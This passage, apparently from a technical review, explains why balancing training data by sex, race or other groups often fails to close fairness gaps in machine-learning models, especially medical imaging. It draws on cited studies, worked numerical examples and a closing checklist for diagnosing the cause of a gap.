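| Skin lesions | Age | Raumanns and colleagues | Younger patients still did best |
| Skin cancer | Sex | *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* | Little effect, and the network still favoured men |
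| Depression, from video | Gender | Cheong and colleagues | Three of four measures got worse |
| Depression, from activity | Gender | Cheong and colleagues | More equal accuracy, less equal rates of positive predictions |
| Schizophrenia, from activity | Gender | Cheong and colleagues | Slightly narrowed a small gap |
| Gender classification | Race | Bahiru and colleagues | More than halved the racial gap for women, with little change for men |
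| Gender classification, from guessed labels | Gender | Dong and colleagues | Large improvement with diverse photographs, harm with women only |
| Face detection | Sex | Moussi and colleagues | Including women helped them but widened the gap |
| Face detection | Ethnicity | Moussi and colleagues | Including black people helped them but left a gap |
| Face recognition | Gender | Albiero and colleagues | Equal shares did not minimize the gap |
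| Face recognition | Race | Gwilliam and colleagues | More African faces worked better than equal shares |
| Census predictions | Gender | Zhioua and colleagues | Random additions of women widened most gaps |

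## Why equal numbers can leave a gap

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a million scans of women and a million of men, and the model finds 90% of tumours in men but only 80% in women. The model had plenty of scans of women, and they counted as much in training as the scans of men, so the hospital has to look for another cause. The scans may show less of the tumour in women, or women's recorded diagnoses may be less reliable. The gap may also have little to do with sex if the model does badly on older patients, who are more often women.

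### Features that reveal less about one group

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) gives medical examples of unequal noise. Breast tissue partly obscures a frontal chest X-ray, and abdominal ultrasound produces poorer images of obese patients. Sometimes the record lacks the relevant information. Hormone levels fluctuate more in women than in men and affect many diagnoses, so a model without hormone measurements will often have a harder task in women. More scans can't close such a gap, because even the optimal predictor has it (Chen and colleagues, Proposition 1). The shortened videos in D-Vlog may be another example of unequal noise.

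Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, consider whether anatomy explains why networks trained only on women still did worse on women for collapsed lung. Anatomy can't be the whole explanation, because the gap for this disease ran the other way in CheXpert, as noted earlier, and women's anatomy doesn't change between datasets. Differences in how hospitals selected, scanned or labelled patients must also matter. A better test of an anatomical explanation is to add a measurement that avoids the suspected obstacle. If the gap narrows, the original features probably lacked information about one group.

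Poor records can have the same effect as poor images. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines an algorithm that predicts colorectal cancer partly from patients' reported family history. Family history predicted cancer in white patients but not in black patients, apparently because black patients' records were less reliable. Data from more black patients would not have solved this problem if their family histories were equally unreliable. Adding race to the algorithm improved its predictions and increased the share of black participants among those classified as high-risk.

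A feature can also relate differently to the outcome in each group. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* found a gap between the sexes in two heart-disease data sets that persisted after oversampling women. The features that mattered most for men conflicted with those that mattered most for women, and oversampling sometimes lowered overall performance. *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* fitted separate logistic regressions to molecular data from African American and European American patients. The correlation between the two groups' coefficients ranged from −0.14 to 0.26. These low correlations probably overstate the difference between the groups, because noisy estimates correlate poorly even when the true relationships are the same. To test for this cause, a developer can add group membership as a feature,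 or train a separate model for each group, and check whether the gap narrows on new data.

### The same noise for everyone

Noise can create a gap even when it affects every person equally. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) proves this for linear regression with unlimited data. In an example adapted from the paper, a university predicts students' knowledge from a test. Knowledge has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 in group A, and a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 in group B. The test adds random error with a variance of 1 to everyone's score.

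Because the scores are noisy, the best-fitting line pulls every prediction towards the overall average. It therefore underestimates the group that is above average and overestimates the group that is below.

| Group sizes | A overestimated by | B underestimated by | Gap in average error | Gap in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twice as large as B | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Equal | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

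Balancing the group sizes nearly closes the gap in squared error but hardly changes the gap in average error. This second gap equals the difference between the groups' average scores multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that comes from noise. The university could remove it by using a more reliable test or by giving each group its own baseline. With separate baselines, though, students who know the same amount get different predictions if they belong to different groups.

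Khani and Liang added noise to three real data sets. The noise widened the fairness gaps in predicting school grades and community crime rates, where the groups differed in average and variance. It had no effect on the gap in predicting law students' grades, where the groups were similar.

### Discrimination that no model can remove

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, divide unfairness into a part due to the data's distribution and a part due to the developer's choices. They start from the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve while keeping its fairness gap within a limit α:

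F(α) = max P(h(X) = Y) over all classifiers h whose gap is at most α.

No algorithm can exceed this limit, which measures *aleatoric discrimination*. *Epistemic discrimination* is how far an actual model falls short of the limit.

Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a data set would repay a loan, and one feature reveals exactly who would. The feature is missing for 10% of men and 70% of women. The best model has to guess when the feature is missing, so it is right about 95% of men and 65% of women. If the data set has equal numbers of men and women, overall accuracy is 80%. No model can be more accurate for women, so a model can close the gap only by being less accurate for men, which lowers overall accuracy to 65% at most.

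Wang and colleagues estimated the limit for several data sets. Their method gives an upper bound, and every existing fairness algorithm gives a lower bound because it produces an actual classifier. On the census data and COMPAS, two of the algorithms came close to the upper bound, so a better algorithm could gain little there.

Wang and colleagues then randomly erased 10% of the feature values for men in the census data and white defendants in COMPAS, and 10%, 50% or 70% for women and black defendants. They filled each blank with the most common value for that feature. As more values went missing from one group, the limit itself fell, and fairness algorithms could equalize the groups only by giving up more and more accuracy. The size of the drop is weak evidence of what happens with real records, because the erasures were artificial and the classifiers were trained and tested on the same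 data to imitate an unlimited supply of data. Part of the drop may also come from the crude method of filling blanks, which discards the information that a value was missing. A hospital can easily look for this problem by counting missing values in each group.

### Wrong labels

If a model is right about 90% of both sexes, but 10% of women's test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy for women is

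0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

The measured eight-point gap is not real, and more data with the same kind of labels won't remove it. Petersen and colleagues note that a model can learn the right rule from randomly mislabelled examples, though it needs more examples than it would with correct labels. They cite a study of chest X-rays in which labels were least reliable for the oldest patients.

Systematic errors are worse because they can hide a real gap. If doctors often overlook a heart disease in women, a model that also overlooks it will look correct on a test set that uses their diagnoses as labels. Petersen and colleagues also describe a commercial program that used past health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Groups with less access to care had lower costs, so the program underestimated their needs.

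Accuracy figures based on the original labels can't reveal such errors. The best evidence comes from checking a sample from each group with a more reliable method, such as a biopsy. In one dermatology study, training a model further on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly narrowed the gap between skin colours. That training added new images as well as better labels, so the study doesn't show how much the labels contributed to the improvement.

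### Different shares of positive cases

Suppose a blood test averages 1 in people with a disease and −1 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The test works equally well in two groups of the same size, but half of group A and only a fifth of group B have the disease. A model that can infer group membership, and predicts disease whenever the probability exceeds one half, gives these results:

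| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 84% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 89% |
| AUC | 92% | 92% |

The model misses a far larger share of disease cases in group B, although its accuracy is higher there. The AUCs are equal, so the model ranks patients equally well in both groups, and the gap comes from the cutoff. A lower cutoff for group B would raise the true positive rate there but also cause more false alarms.

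Unequal label shares can also teach a model a shortcut. In the collection of celebrity photographs, about half of the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. With 1,000 of each, there would be 500 blond women and 70 blond men, so gender would still help to predict hair colour. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, therefore study *joint balancing*, which gives each example the weight

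P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z),

where Y is the label and Z the group. A blond man gets a weight of about 4.1 and a blond woman 0.57. After weighting, 28.5% of each sex is blond and gender no longer predicts hair colour.

Even this can fail. Schrouff and colleagues divide the features into a core part C, which is causally connected to the label but not to the group, and the rest, R. Joint balancing works, given enough data and a suitable model, if

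C ⊥ Z | Y and R ⊥ (Y, C) | Z.

The first condition means that people with the same label have the same distribution of core features in both groups. The second means that, within a group, the other features carry no information about the label or the core features. If both conditions hold, a model trained on the balanced data relies only on the core features, and its error rate stays the same however strongly group and label are correlated among future users.

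The conditions are more likely to hold when the label causes the features, such as when a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. They usually fail when the features cause the label, such as when the text of a review determines whether readers find it helpful. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still work when they fail.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this on digit images, reviews and the celebrity photographs. In the first two, they added an artificial marker to represent the group, such as coloured noise above a digit. The test sets had no correlation between group and label.

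| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour correlated with label | 72% | 38% |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, with a second misleading marker | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, with a colour that depends on both digit and group | 67% | 0% |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | 56% | 9% |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 58% | 40% |
| Celebrities, original data | 79% | 31% |
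| Celebrities, jointly balanced | 84% | 67% |

Balancing the digits failed when a second marker was also correlated with the label, because the researchers had balanced only the first. Balancing failed completely when the colour mixed information about group and label. Balancing the celebrity photographs improved results greatly but left a large gap. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another attribute is correlated with hair colour, because penalising the model for depending on gender made the worst-performing group do even worse. This evidence is indirect, since they didn't identify the attribute. They advise against balancing by default and show that combining it with such a penalty can work worse than using the penalty alone.

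### Harder cases

In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one group is both larger and harder to classify. They generated artificial data for men and women and flipped up to half of the women's training labels. With no flipped labels, the gap was smallest when each sex made up half of the data. As they flipped more labels, the share of women that gave the smallest gap rose. With 40% of the women's labels flipped, a training set that was 80% female had a gap 10.6 points smaller than a balanced one.

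They found a similar pattern in real images. Networks trained on equal numbers of celebrity photographs of men and women did worse on men. Changing the mix to 80% men narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy. On chest X-rays, networks trained on balanced data did slightly worse on women, and the best mix was 60% women. The researchers had equalized the label shares in both collections, so differences in label shares can't explain the gaps.

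Claucich and colleagues call a group harder if the model does worse on it after balanced training. This measure of difficulty is the weak point, because it describes the gap without explaining it. They acknowledge that the model might do worse on a group because the group's members vary more. They also report that ensembles narrowed the gap while improving results for both sexes, but Schweighofer and colleagues found that ensembles can widen gaps.

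Oversampling the harder group isn't always right, either. In an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease, Petersen and colleagues increased the share of women among a fixed number of brain scans, and the model improved slightly for both women and men. Their explanation is that if both sexes follow the same rule but one has noisier data, the model learns more about both from the cleaner examples.

Which group a developer should sample more depends on how much the groups have in common. Suppose measurements have a variance of 1 in men and 4 in women. If both sexes have the same threshold, one man's measurement provides as much information about it as four women's, so the developer should collect data on men. If each sex has its own threshold, men's measurements don't help estimate the women's threshold. By the allocation formula of Rolf and colleagues with p = 1, women should then make up two thirds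 of the sample.

### Categories that hide smaller groups

A data set can be balanced by race and still contain very few people from some communities. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses records of 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department, which divide four broad racial groups into 26 smaller ones. Of about 11,000 Asian patients, 4,027 were Chinese and only 500 were Korean, while almost 5,000 gave no further detail. Doubling the number of Asian patients from the same source would add about 500 Korean patients.

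Movva and colleagues tested models that predict hospital admission, critical illness and return visits. Performance often varied more within broad groups than between them. On their main measure, the models did significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for white patients as a whole on all three tasks. Some of this variation arises because the measure tends to be lower when outcomes are rarer. AUC is less affected by how common outcomes are, and for hospital admission it differed significantly only within the black group. Error rates differed within all four broad groups.

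A gap between recorded groups can also come from a difference in another trait, such as age. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients under 60 and 70% of older patients, whatever their sex. If 60% of the women and 30% of the men are in the older group, the model's accuracy is 78% for women and 84% for men. Balancing the data by sex would leave this gap, but comparing women and men of the same age would show that age explains it.

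Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for groups without relying on recorded categories. They trained a network to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, then used an algorithm to sort 22,281 test images into 15 clusters. Accuracy was 87% for women and 88% for men, but it ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters. The clusters reflected how staff took the image, for instance from the front or the side, more than patients' demographics. Two clusters had similar recorded characteristics but true positive rates of 39% and 15%, so something missing from the records probably affected the network's performance.

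The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The algorithm used the network's predictions to form the clusters, so it could group images with similar predictions. In the worst cluster, the network classified almost every image as positive, including 98% of those from patients without the condition. An auditor should treat such clusters as leads and check whether the difference also appears in new images.

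### Latent separation

*Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) found that a group's share of the data predicted performance poorly. One score had a correlation of −0.97 with how far a group's data was from the overall data. Its correlation with the group's share was 0.37 and not statistically significant. For combinations of race and gender, neither correlation was significant.

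Alloula and colleagues use distance to predict when balancing will help. Across the eleven allocations described earlier, the slopes of balanced accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.14, which corresponds to a gain of up to 14 points for the group.

The usual explanations did not consistently predict these slopes. A group's rarity predicted them poorly, as did its starting accuracy in the skin lesion data. But groups with lower starting accuracy gained more in the chest X-ray data (a correlation of 0.52) and the toxic comment data (0.93). Someone building a comment filter would therefore have done well to collect more examples from the groups with the lowest starting accuracy.

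Alloula and colleagues looked instead at the network's *representation* of each example, the list of numbers from which its last layer makes a prediction. *Latent separation* is how far apart two groups' representations are among examples with the same label. If women and men with a disease have similar representations, and so do women and men without it, a rule learned from men should also work for women.

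Their theorem measures this distance by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let Z now be the representation, Y the label and A the group. If

TV(Z | Y = y, A = 1; Z | Y = y, A = 0) ≤ ε

for both labels, then any two last layers trained on different allocations satisfy

|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|,

where Acc(a) is balanced accuracy in group a and Acc is balanced accuracy overall. The proof has three steps:

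1. The overall distribution for a label is a mixture of the two groups' distributions, so each group lies within ε of it.
2. A last layer simply marks out a region of representations to call positive. Its accuracy in a group therefore differs from its overall accuracy by at most ε.
3. This holds for both last layers, which gives 2ε, plus any difference in their overall accuracy.

For example, if ε is 0.03 and the two models' overall accuracy differs by one point, changing the allocation can shift a group's accuracy by at most seven points. The theorem guarantees that allocation has little effect when separation is low, but the effect can also be small when separation is high.

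If two groups with the same label have representations within ε of each other, their true positive rates can differ by at most ε. A model with a true fairness gap of 10 percentage points in these rates must therefore have a separation of at least 0.10 between the groups' representations. If a developer measures a much smaller separation, the measurement is too low.

Alloula and colleagues measured separation for each number in the representation and averaged the results. This average can easily understate the separation of the full representations, because small differences can add up. If two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,024 independent numbers, the average separation is 0.04, but the separation of the full representations is 0.89, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Small samples have the opposite effect and overstate separation. In the skin data, even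 randomly chosen groups had a measured separation above 0.25. The measured value is best used to rank attributes, and the evidence for that ranking has to come from experiments.

In the clearest experiment, a network learned to tell whether coloured digits were odd or even. The groups of digits below five and digits five or above were about twice as far apart as the groups of red and green digits. When the researchers left one range of digits out of the fine-tuning data, accuracy on that range fell sharply, but leaving out a colour made almost no difference. Both pairs of groups had equal sizes, label shares and starting accuracy, so these factors could not explain the different results.

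Attributes with greater separation also had steeper slopes on X-rays, skin lesions and comments. The skin data had only five attributes to compare, so a correlation there would have to be about 0.88 to reach significance. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks instead of just the last layer, correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. They describe these as equally strong, which overstates the lower correlations.

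They also penalized a network for separating groups during its first training. Measured separation fell by about 13%, and the average slope for five attributes fell from 0.01 to zero. But overall accuracy fell from 79% to 74%, so the network may simply have lost useful information. They describe the evidence for a causal role as preliminary.

In the most practical test, Alloula and colleagues used two radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. They first measured separation, then trained a new last layer on 16,000 chest X-rays with different allocations. The correlation between separation and sensitivity to allocation ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing by gender or race had little effect. Balancing by view (frontal or lateral) or by procedure (portable or fixed scanner) raised the groups' average accuracy by about three points according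 to the paper's text, though a figure caption gives two points for one model. A hospital fine-tuning such a model should probably make sure it has enough images from each type of scanner before trying to balance the sexes.

The results don't show that a hospital can ignore sex or race. The experiments redistributed a fixed number of examples and covered only yes-or-no tasks, and the effects were mostly modest. When only the last layer changed, as the theorem assumes, no slope exceeded two points. The groups were also broad, so even if the split between white and non-white patients doesn't matter, the share of Korean or Brazilian patients might. Alloula and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their method to justify not investing in data for marginalised groups. They recommend reporting the method's uncertainty and consulting experts in the field.

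### Finding the cause

Zhang and Dullerud (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared nine methods for making classifiers fairer. The methods that equalized performance between groups did so by worsening performance for every group. Zhang and Dullerud therefore recommend looking for the cause of a gap before trying to correct it.

Petersen and colleagues would first check that the gap is real, since unreliable test labels distort every later comparison. The hospital could have specialists re-examine a few hundred test cases from each sex. If the gap remains, it can run four checks, starting with those that say most about whether to collect more data:

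1. **Learning curves by group.** If the women's error is still falling as the training set grows, more scans of women will probably help. If both curves have levelled off at different heights, more scans of the same kind probably won't.
2. **Disagreement between retrained models.** If retraining on random subsets changes the predictions much more for women than for men, variance is a likely cause, and the hospital can collect more scans of women or use a simpler model. If the models agree with each other but are wrong, they may be too simple, or the features or labels may be at fault.
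3. **Noise estimates.** Ask several specialists to diagnose the same scans. If they disagree more about women, compare their answers with biopsies or another more reliable test. This can show whether the scans lack information or the original labels are wrong. An ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is a weaker substitute.
4. **Latent separation.** If more data still seems worthwhile, measure separation by sex, age, scanner and view to decide which examples to collect first. Then retrain the model with two different shares of the most separated groups, to confirm that the share really affects their accuracy.
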